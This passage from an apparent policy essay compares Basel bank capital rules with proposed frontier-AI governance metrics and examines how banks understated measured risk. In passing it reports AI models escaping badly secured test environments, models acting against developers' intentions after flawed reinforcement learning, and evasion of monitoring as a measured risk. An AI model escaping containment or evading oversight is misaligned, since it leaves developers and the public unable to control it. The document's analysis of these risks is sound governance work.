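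The leverage ratio sets the capital requirement in the third column because the bank holds so many assets with low risk weights. For a bank funded like this one, that happens whenever the average risk weight, after the floor is applied, is below 37.5%, since 8% of 37.5% is 3%. The Committee calls the leverage ratio a "backstop" because it protects against the possibility that the low weights are wrong.

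The leverage ratio has a drawback that Basel I foresaw. The bank in the third column could swap nearly 15 million francs of government bonds for company loans without needing more capital. A bank limited only by the leverage ratio therefore has a reason to take more risk, while one limited only by risk weights has a reason to look for assets whose weights are too low. Using both rules makes each of these harder to do, but it also makes the system more complicated.

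### Supervisors, disclosure and the largest banks

All of these calculations belong to what Basel II called Pillar 1, the minimum requirements. Under Pillar 2, supervisory review, the supervisor looks at risks that the formulas leave out and can require more capital for them. If the example bank's company loans were all to hotels in one resort, its supervisor might require extra capital equal to 2% of risk-weighted assets, or 1.14 million francs on the Basel I figure of 57 million. The supervisor can also act when a bank arranges its business to keep exposures out of the leverage ratio. Because Pillar 2 relies on judgement, supervisors can catch things that no formula would, but two supervisors may treat the same bank differently.

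Pillar 3 requires banks to disclose their capital ratios and much of the detail behind them, including a table that reconciles the total assets in their accounts with their exposure under the leverage ratio. Disclosure is meant to let investors see when a bank is taking too much risk and charge it more for funds. This depends on the published numbers reflecting the bank's actual risk. Esho and colleagues show that average risk weights at the largest international banks have declined steadily since the 1990s, while the banks' borrowing relative to their capital rose sharply before the financial crisis. An investor who looked only at the risk weights would have concluded that these banks were becoming safer.

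Basel III added buffers on top of the 8% minimum. The main one is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and a bank that falls short of it can keep operating but must retain part of its profits. With a ratio of 8.8% under the fixed weights, the example bank meets the minimum but has filled only about a third of the buffer. It could therefore spend at most 20% of its earnings on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

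The largest banks must hold a further capital surcharge because their failure would do more damage. The Committee scores each large bank on indicators such as its size and its dealings with other financial firms. Banks that score above a cutoff must hold an extra 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets, entirely in shareholders' money. The Committee deliberately left the top band empty at first and will add a higher one if a bank ever enters it, so that further growth can always raise a bank's surcharge. These banks' minimum leverage ratio also rises by half the surcharge, so a bank with a 2% surcharge needs 4% instead of 3%. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, publishes the banks' names each year. The FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) contained 29 banks, two of which had moved into a higher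 band and one into a lower band.

### What the arithmetic depends on

The Committee could write these rules because banking already had reliable accounts, a long record of defaults and a common unit for measuring both risk and protection. An AI rule with the same design would need a substitute for each.

Every calculation starts from an asset's value in the bank's books. Auditors check that the loans exist and that the bank has valued them by accepted rules, so a supervisor has checked figures to start from. In 1988, the Basel Committee warned that countries' different treatment of money set aside for losses could distort comparisons between banks, but these differences were known and fairly small beside what the banks' accounts had in common.

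Loan defaults are also common enough to count. The Committee based its correlations for company loans on years of default data from supervisors in the Group of Ten. For household loans, it worked backwards from the losses in supervisors' records and the capital that large banks already thought they needed. Practice was less settled on how much more banks lose per default in a recession, so the Committee found no adequate basis for a single rule and left banks on the advanced version to make their own estimates. The data are thinnest for the safest borrowers. A bank with 500 borrowers who each have a PD of 0.03% would expect one default in about seven years, yet that PD gives their loans a risk weight of only 14%.

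A bank's losses and its capital are both amounts of money. A million francs of capital absorbs a million francs of losses, whether they come from mortgages or company loans, so it makes sense to add the two risks together and hold one buffer against the total. The surcharge on the largest banks is an exception because it concerns damage to others, which does not appear in the bank's accounts. The Basel Committee had no formula for turning this damage into a capital requirement. Instead, it built a score from indicators and set the size of the surcharge by what it calls a "policy judgement". The harm that AI safety rules are meant to prevent would also fall mostly on people outside the company, so the surcharge is probably a closer model for those rules than the formula for loans.

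## What could serve as a risk weight for frontier AI?

A bank's capital ratio combines coverage, risk grading and the capital requirement in one calculation. The rule covers every asset with a weight above zero, riskier assets get larger weights, and the bank must hold capital equal to at least 8% of the weighted total. Because the requirement rises smoothly as a bank adds assets, the exact point where coverage begins matters little.

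No AI measure does all of this. Existing laws and proposals split the work between several instruments.

| Job | In banking | Nearest AI instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is covered | Any bank holding assets with a weight above zero | Compute thresholds, sometimes with a revenue test |
| Grading the risk | The risk weight | Capability thresholds, perplexity, composite scores |
| Fixing the size of the buffer | 8% of risk-weighted assets, held as capital | None agreed |

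### Compute as a first filter

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify these state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

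An Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a thousand of them would perform about 10^25 operations in a year, and ten thousand would perform about 10^26. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the cost of renting enough hardware at roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

Heim and Koessler's case for compute starts from a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute predict text better, models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each correlation is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Its advantages are mostly practical. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can report how much compute they will use before they start. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the amount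 without seeing the model or its data. A developer that cuts compute to escape the rule ends up with a weaker model unless it also improves its methods.

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute only to identify which models need a closer look. Because compute is a crude measure, it should trigger only duties that are light or easy to reverse, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Test results should then determine whether more burdensome duties apply. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

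The link between compute and capability has loosened since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. At the time, later training usually added only about 1% to the total. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with this shift. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. The European and Californian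 rules partly avoid this problem by counting later training too, but neither counts the compute a released model uses to answer questions.

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the European threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The state laws still cover a developer with one larger model, but some frontier models already fall below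 the threshold meant to identify them.

### How a capability threshold works

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, shows how test results lead to safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice (someone with basic technical training) create a known biological threat.

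OpenAI first runs cheap, repeatable automated tests, such as questions on laboratory work. If a model scores high enough, the company runs slower and more expensive checks, including work with outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises the company's leadership, which decides whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release and, for a Critical model, during development as well.

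In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automatically monitoring conversations on biology, and banning users who tried to misuse it.

A capability threshold tracks danger much more closely than a count of operations does, but it grades risk only in steps. Under the Basel formula, halving the estimated probability of default on a company loan can cut its risk weight from 92% to 70%. Under a capability threshold, a model can improve a great deal without any change in its safeguards, and then a small further improvement triggers all of them. The steps also can't be added up. A bank can add its risk-weighted mortgages to its risk-weighted company loans, but nobody can say whether a model rated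 High in both biology and cyberattacks is twice as dangerous as one rated High only in biology.

A company can also rewrite its own safety framework. Mehta points out that Anthropic's earlier policies committed the company to pause under certain conditions, and that a 2026 rewrite replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Outside checks are possible, but the evidence behind them is hard to publish. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move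 faster. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A bank's auditor also sees confidential records, but accounting rules define what counts as a loan and how to value it.

### Perplexity as a common scale

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that the industry base common limits on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity is a continuous measure that every developer already uses internally.

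A language model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. If the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 8. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

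A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea part of a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to developers that broke the rules.

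One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects better training methods as well as bigger training runs. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 detailed these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

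The first problem with using loss is that it measures only pretraining and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz observes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. A limit on perplexity would have missed almost all the progress made in those three years.

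Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit. Compute is much harder to disguise. The third is that if only pretraining is limited, developers will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, from Anthropic's reply, that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

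Comparing developers would also be difficult because, as Mowshowitz notes, companies split text into different units and train on different data, both of which affect the score. A limit would first need a common definition, as bank capital did before 1988. For perplexity, this would require at least an agreed body of secret test text and a standard way of scoring it. A technical committee could probably produce both, but they would not address Kaplan's objections.

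These objections are strongest against using perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan himself says Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some figures of this kind, on AI's share of the company's research, the oversight of its agents and its allocation of compute. Perplexity could be a useful second measure, as the leverage ratio is in Basel III, if the first measure captures reinforcement learning.

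### Mehta's three metrics

Mehta's July 2026 proposal is the closest anyone has come to a complete Basel-style rule for AI. It applies to models that developers use internally, and combines a measure of potential damage with two measures of how well the developer understands the model.

Effective compute-at-risk stands in for risk-weighted assets:

Effective compute-at-risk = compute × autonomy × reach

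Autonomy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most independent system in the industry, with unrestricted tools and the ability to work on long tasks. Reach also runs from 0 to 1, and measures how many users and systems a model could affect relative to the most widely deployed model.

A model trained with 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, has a score of 10^26 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4 × 10^25. If the developer moves it into a closed test environment and its reach falls to 0.01, the score drops to 8 × 10^23, a fiftieth of the original. The model is still just as capable, and could regain its reach in an afternoon if someone connected it to other systems. Mehta therefore adds a small floor on reach for any model above a capability threshold, and has the regulator recalculate the score whenever reach changes. He doesn't say how high the floor should be. At 0.05, the isolated model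 would score 4 × 10^24, a tenth of the original. The incidents Reuters reported in October, in which models escaped badly secured test environments, suggest that the floor should not be very low.

The second metric, cumulative red-team hours, measures how thoroughly people have tested the model by trying to make it misbehave. Each tester's hours are multiplied by one weight for independence from the developer and another for access to the model. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, and access only through the public interface has a weight of 0.2. The third, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long or unfamiliar tasks.

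Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent with about 400 users inside its company and write access to a system that feeds the company's products. It was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and his best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, which give a score of 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so Mehta uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25, and the developer would have to disclose more to get a lower score. The higher values double the score to 6.4 × 10^25 and move the model into the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10^25.

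The testing hours for the same model look like this:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the developer is 412 short. Its own team would need about 1,370 more hours to make up the difference. A national institute would need 1,030 with its present access but only 412 with full access. The formula therefore gives developers a reason to grant independent testers more access, which may be the most useful idea in the proposal.

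The model also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the 0.75 the tier requires. As a result, the developer must isolate it from most of the network, suspend its access to the product system until an independent audit, and stop adding users or tools. The model can move to a lower tier only after an independent evaluation.

The weights, tiers and minimums in this example are illustrative and uncalibrated, and the paper contains no experiments. Mehta proposes a pilot at a single company as the next step, along with published tables so that any trained evaluator would assign the same values for autonomy and reach. These tables would serve the same purpose as Basel's standardised approach.

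Even with complete data, the formula would not measure harm. A bank can multiply its estimates for a loan to get an expected loss in francs, but multiplying a model's compute by its autonomy and reach gives only a number of "weighted" operations. A model with ten times the compute of another, a tenth of the reach and the same autonomy gets the same score, but there is no evidence that the two are equally dangerous.

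Scoring models against the industry leader causes another problem. Suppose a model has half as many users as the most widely deployed one, giving it a reach of 0.5. If the leading model's user base doubles, the first model's reach falls to 0.25 and its score halves, even though it can do as much damage as before. Mehta regards this moving reference point as an advantage for monitoring the whole sector. Relative scores are reasonable for ranking firms, and the Basel Committee uses them to identify the largest banks. But they are a poor basis for deciding how much protection each model needs, because the requirements could loosen as the industry became more dangerous.

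### Money and permits

Some people with experience in finance would rather keep the requirement financial, as it is in banking. A developer would hold a reserve that grew with the risk of misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims other than the intended ones. In one version, the reserve would be a few per cent of revenue for a narrow model with formally checked outputs, and at least a fifth for a powerful one whose reasoning nobody can verify. Because the developer would bear this cost before any accident, it would have a reason to invest in safety even if it doubted that a court would hold it liable.

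A reserve held by frontier AI developers would differ from what Basel requires, since bank capital is not money set aside. Capital rules matter because banks borrow nearly everything they lend. Frontier developers have raised much of their money from shareholders, so a Basel-style ratio of capital to assets would probably require little of them. The people most at risk from an AI accident are also not the developer's creditors. A reserve would help them only if the law gave them a claim on it, so it would need liability rules as well.

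A reserve would also be too small for the largest harms. A 20% reserve on annual revenue of $50 billion would be $10 billion, which might compensate the victims of a serious cyberattack but would cover very little of the damage from an engineered pandemic. Financial buffers are therefore best suited to costly but limited harms, which are also the harms for which insurers could eventually gather enough claims to set a price.

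Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a market instead. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need permits for their share. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier for the permits it needs. A run of 10^26 operations would need permits for 8 × 10^25 operations at a multiplier of 0.8, or 1.5 × 10^26 at a multiplier of 1.5. Developers could trade permits, and the money from auctioning them could pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries.

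The multiplier is effectively a risk weight, and unlike a capability threshold, it gives developers a continuous reason to improve. Christoph's permits would also cap the whole industry, which the Basel standards have never attempted. They let banks grow as large as they like if their capital grows too. But carbon trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The danger from a training run depends heavily on who carries it out and how, so the multiplier would have to capture nearly everything that matters. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up their runs to avoid the rules, but he argues that imperfect pricing is better than none and cites bank capital rules as an example.

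### The missing equivalent of capital

Bank capital is useful because it absorbs losses even from causes nobody foresaw, which the permits, testing hours and capability thresholds cannot do. If 1,000 hours of testing miss a flaw and the model causes an accident, those hours cover none of the victims' losses.

In Basel's terms, most of what Mehta calls buffers would belong in the risk weight. A bank that checks its borrowers more carefully can justify a lower estimated probability of default, which reduces its risk-weighted assets, but it still needs capital equal to 8% of those assets. Testing and monitoring an AI model are like checking borrowers, because they make an accident less likely or the estimate of its likelihood more accurate. Isolating a model from networks reduces the damage it could do, much as collateral reduces the loss on a loan. Once these measures have been used to lower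 the score, nothing is left that corresponds to the 8% capital requirement.

Mehta acknowledges much of this. He writes that there is "no accounting identity to audit" in AI, and that no institution could step in after a failure as a central bank does when it lends to banks in a crisis. He also says that ratios and tiers might give a false impression of rigour. He responds that he borrows only the function of the Basel rules, and that a pilot would show whether the metrics work. This is a good reason to run the pilot, but the proposal would still lack the buffer.

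Losses from an AI accident would be absorbed mostly by things outside the developer, such as software companies that can fix flaws quickly, hospitals with spare beds, vaccine stocks and backups of important data. A rule could make developers pay for some of these in proportion to a measured risk. This would be closer to a capital requirement than any number of testing hours. The regulator would still need to decide how much protection a given risk score requires, and it has no common unit for comparing risk with protection.

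The first international AI rules will probably sort models into a few tiers, each with a fixed set of safeguards. Compute would probably determine which models are examined, and capability tests would determine each model's tier. The nearest precedent is the Basel surcharge on the largest banks, which has bands that regulators set by judgement. A true ratio for AI would require a record of incidents long enough to show how much harm each safeguard prevents. Cyberattacks may be common enough to provide such a record within a few years, but catastrophes are too rare.

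## How did banks lower their measured risk without becoming safer?

When a rule ties capital to measured risk, a bank can lower its capital requirement either by taking less risk or by changing something the measurement depends on without reducing the risk itself. Economists call the second option regulatory arbitrage, and it is often cheaper. Banks found several ways to do this under Basel I and Basel II, most of them legal and some explicitly approved by regulators. AI developers would have the same two options under any rule that tied their required safeguards to a score.

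### Picking the riskiest asset with a given weight

Basel I gave every company loan a risk weight of 100%. Suppose a bank can lend 10 million francs to a secure company and earn 100,000 a year after expected losses, or lend it to a risky one and earn 200,000. Either loan requires 800,000 francs of capital, so the bank earns 12.5% on that capital from the first and 25% from the second. If it replaces the secure loan with the risky one, its capital ratio stays the same but it becomes more likely to fail.

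Government bonds required even less capital. Basel I gave a risk weight of zero to the bonds of governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, whatever the state of their finances, so a bank could buy them entirely with borrowed money. The riskiest of these bonds usually paid the most interest. In 2009 and 2010, investors began to doubt whether some eurozone governments could repay their debts. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) point out in *Securitization without risk transfer* that banks' exposure to these governments showed up in their leverage ratios but not in their risk-weighted ratios. It is hard to say how much of this exposure was arbitrage, because banks also hold government bonds as a reserve they can sell quickly.

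### Moving assets outside the rule

Acharya and colleagues mainly study conduits, shell companies that banks set up and managed. Conduits bought assets that typically matured in three to five years, such as mortgages and securities backed by loans. They paid for these assets with commercial paper, short-term debt that they usually had to repay within a month. By July 2007, conduits owed $1.3 trillion in commercial paper. Most of the lenders were money market funds, which considered this debt safe because a bank had promised to repay them if the conduit couldn't.

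The amount of capital the bank needed depended on the wording of that promise. If the bank promised to pay whatever happened, American regulators called this a credit guarantee and required as much capital as if the bank owned the assets. If it promised to pay only while the assets were not in default, they called it a liquidity guarantee, on the theory that it covered only a temporary shortage of cash, and at first required no capital.

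Banks then defined default in ways that took a long time to trigger, such as late payments rising above a set level. An investor whose paper matured in less than a month could almost always be repaid before then. The liquidity guarantee therefore protected investors about as well as a credit guarantee. In 2004 the regulators settled on a tenth of the normal capital requirement. For $100 million of company loans, a bank needed $8 million of capital if it held them itself and $800,000 if it put them in a conduit.

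American banks also had to meet a leverage requirement, which should have prevented this. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar shells, and after it collapsed in 2001, accountants wrote a rule that would have put conduits back on the banks' balance sheets. But the rule exempted conduits if an outsider had taken on their expected loss. Expected losses on highly rated assets were tiny, so a bank could qualify by selling notes that covered about 0.1% of the assets, by one industry group's estimate, and keep the risk of any larger losses. Citibank restructured two conduits with about $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

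There is strong evidence that banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements, though they may have had other reasons too. Acharya and colleagues studied 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees, but not of credit guarantees, which gave investors the same protection but saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold full capital against conduits, and their banks sponsored none.

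In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, and lenders to conduits stopped renewing their loans. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full, and the banks took the losses. Acharya and colleagues put those losses at between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had sponsored conduits with $69 billion of commercial paper, more than twice its $31 billion of Tier 1 capital.

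### Writing the contract to fit the rule

When calculating how much capital they needed, banks under Basel I had to count half the amount of any promise to lend for more than a year, but none of a shorter promise or one of exactly a year. So banks sold companies 364-day credit lines, which both sides often expected to renew. A credit line renewed once gave the company nearly the same thing as a two-year one but required no capital.

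The shorter contract reduced the bank's risk a little, because the bank could refuse to renew it if the company got into trouble. But companies in trouble tend to draw on their credit lines while they still can, and a bank that cuts off a customer may cause the default it fears. The rules nevertheless exempted the shorter contract completely. Basel II's standardised approach narrowed the gap by counting 20% of the value of most short promises. The final version of Basel III counts 40% for most promises whatever their length, so banks no longer have a reason to limit them to 364 days.

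### Shading the model

Basel II made risk weights much less crude by basing them on banks' own estimates, but this gave banks control over the inputs that determined their required capital. A bank may assign a company a low probability of default (PD) because it made an honest mistake, knows the borrower well, or wants to hold less capital. To show manipulation, a study has to separate the last reason from the other two.

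In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared the default rates that banks' models predicted with actual defaults, using records of individual loans in Germany. Banks there moved to the new approach in stages, so they had loans under both sets of rules at once. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models had predicted. If a bank estimates a default rate of 1% and the true rate is 2%, the formula gives a risk weight of 92% when it should give 115%.

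Loans made under the model-based rules had lower risk weights than the other loans, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money. A bad economy would not by itself explain this difference, because it would have affected both groups. Banks also charged more interest on the loans made under the model-based rules, which is the most damaging finding because it suggests that the people pricing them knew about risks that the regulatory estimates left out. In a 2021 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues add that under-reporting was greatest at the banks that gained most from it.

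The pattern also appeared outside Germany. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) covers 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's models, its risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9 percentage points as a share of total assets, from an average of 51.5%. This would raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

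The fall in measured risk alone proves little, since the Basel Committee had offered lower capital requirements to banks that measured risk better, and banks may also have moved into safer loans. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for types of loan, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, though few banks reported enough detail for a good test. The effect persisted among banks with little capital.

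Mariathasan and Merrouche's evidence on failing banks is more persuasive. At banks without approved models, the reported riskiness of assets rose before the bank failed or needed rescue, as it should have. It did not rise at failing banks with approved models, and it fell at those that also had little capital. Reported riskiness fell less after model approval in countries with stricter external audits. They take this as a sign of manipulation, though a good auditor might also catch honest mistakes.

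When several banks assess the same loan, differences between borrowers can't explain differences between the banks' estimates. Large American loans often have many lenders, and the largest banks must report their estimates of the probability of default on these loans to regulators. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used the reports of 15 banks on nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

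Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the probability of default (PD). A Tier 1 ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a PD about 0.07 percentage points lower, and the gap in PD between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point at the extremes. For a typical loan in the sample, cutting the PD from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight from about 90% to 75%.

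Plosser and Santos have good evidence against two other explanations for the link between thin capital and low risk estimates: that thinly capitalised banks are just optimistic, or that they join only the loans they like. The link also held within the same bank over time, so a permanently optimistic culture can't explain it. It held among banks that had arranged the loan themselves, which have other reasons to take part. It was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to contradict the estimate. However, the study does not show whose estimates were right, and some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

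The clearest evidence comes from trading, where a bank learns the outcome within a day. Banks report their value-at-risk, an amount that trading losses should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter with 63 trading days should therefore have an average of 0.63 breaches, or days when losses exceed that amount, whether the bank trades cautiously or recklessly. In *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. The reports averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter overall, with 0.09 before 2007 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

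The crisis surprised every bank, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The sums were modest, because value-at-risk accounted for only about 4% of these banks' Tier 1 capital in 2008, but the effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

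The Basel rules penalised banks whose losses exceeded their value-at-risk too often, but a bank could still lower its capital requirement by understating its risk. The requirement was three times a bank's ten-day value-at-risk, and the multiplier rose towards four once daily losses had exceeded the model's estimate five or more times in a year. Suppose a bank's true ten-day figure is 100 million francs and it reports 60 million. It needs 180 million of capital when it should have 300 million. Even if it later gets the highest multiplier, it needs only 240 million, unless its supervisor stops it from using the model.

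Begley and colleagues also used the penalty to test for motive. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. The quality of their models is unlikely to have differed that much.

Banks can lower their measured risk without falsifying anything, because they choose, for example, how many years of market history to use and how to simulate future losses. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) found that banks with little equity chose the less conservative methods. A supervisor who looks at one such choice will often find it defensible.

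### Same borrowers, different capital ratios

The Basel Committee tried to measure how much the choice of model mattered by having 32 large banks estimate the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) found that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. A bank with a capital ratio of 10% on typical estimates could have reported anything from 8% to 12%, depending on whose estimates it used. At 8%, its risk-weighted assets would be one and a half times as large as at 12%, for the same loans and capital. Most banks' estimates would have put the ratio much closer to 10%.

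The industry's defence is that most variation in risk weights is legitimate. Europe Economics' *Uses and abuses of modelling adjustments*, which a trade association for banks commissioned, cites a Basel Committee estimate that 75% of the variation reflects real differences in risk. The Committee's 2013 study, which drew on data from more than 100 banks, supports the general point. It found that most of the variation in the banks' average weights came from differences in what they owned, so a low average weight does not prove manipulation.

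That defence doesn't explain disagreement about the same borrower, but there are other innocent explanations. Governments and large companies seldom default, so banks have little data on them, and the spread was widest for governments. Lenders may also know different things about a borrower. Supervisors add to the variation too. In an exercise on trading positions, the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the variation to extra multipliers that supervisors had imposed on particular banks, so some banks looked less safe only because their supervisors were stricter.

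Plosser and Santos, and Begley and colleagues, can rule out most of these explanations. Both papers found that banks' risk estimates became more favourable to them as their capital fell, which should not happen if the differences reflected honest disagreement. The Committee's exercises can't provide evidence about motive, and Mariathasan and Merrouche can provide only indirect evidence.

How much banks manipulated their estimates is less certain. Federal Reserve researchers compared nine banks' figures for shared loans and found that the estimated probabilities of default differed widely, but only a few banks were consistently above or consistently below the median. Deliberate under-reporting of risk probably explains a small part of the total variation and occurs mostly at banks short of capital, whose figures matter most.

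### Would simpler rules work better?

Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, was the best-known advocate of simpler rules. Mariathasan and Merrouche quote his count of about 200,000 risk categories under Basel II. He argued that regulators could not reliably set so many weights from a few decades of data, and that the complexity gave banks endless room to look for low ones. He wanted regulators to rely much more on the leverage ratio, which has no risk weights to manipulate. Behn and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the German loans, arguing in a Cato Institute research brief that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for stability than Basel III's added complexity.

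The usual objection to the leverage ratio is that a rule that doesn't account for risk rewards banks for taking more of it, as Basel I did by giving loans to all companies the same risk weight. Stefan Ingves, who chaired the Basel Committee, responded in a 2014 Stockholm speech, *The international regulatory agenda*, that the leverage ratio was meant to complement the risk weights.

Evidence from bank failures gives some support to using both the risk-weighted capital ratio and the leverage ratio. In an earlier version of their paper, Mariathasan and Merrouche compared how well the two ratios predicted failure between 2007 and 2010. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio did better when it was high. This fits Haldane's argument that elaborate measures work best in the conditions they were designed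 for, but it also suggests that regulators would lose useful information if they dropped risk weights.

Banks can also get round a simple rule by moving assets outside it. American banks had a leverage requirement before the crisis, and they got round it by selling notes worth a thousandth of a conduit's assets. A leverage ratio also depends on how banks value their assets. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite research by Huizinga and Laeven which found that banks overvalued their real estate assets, so even an unweighted ratio could be misleading.

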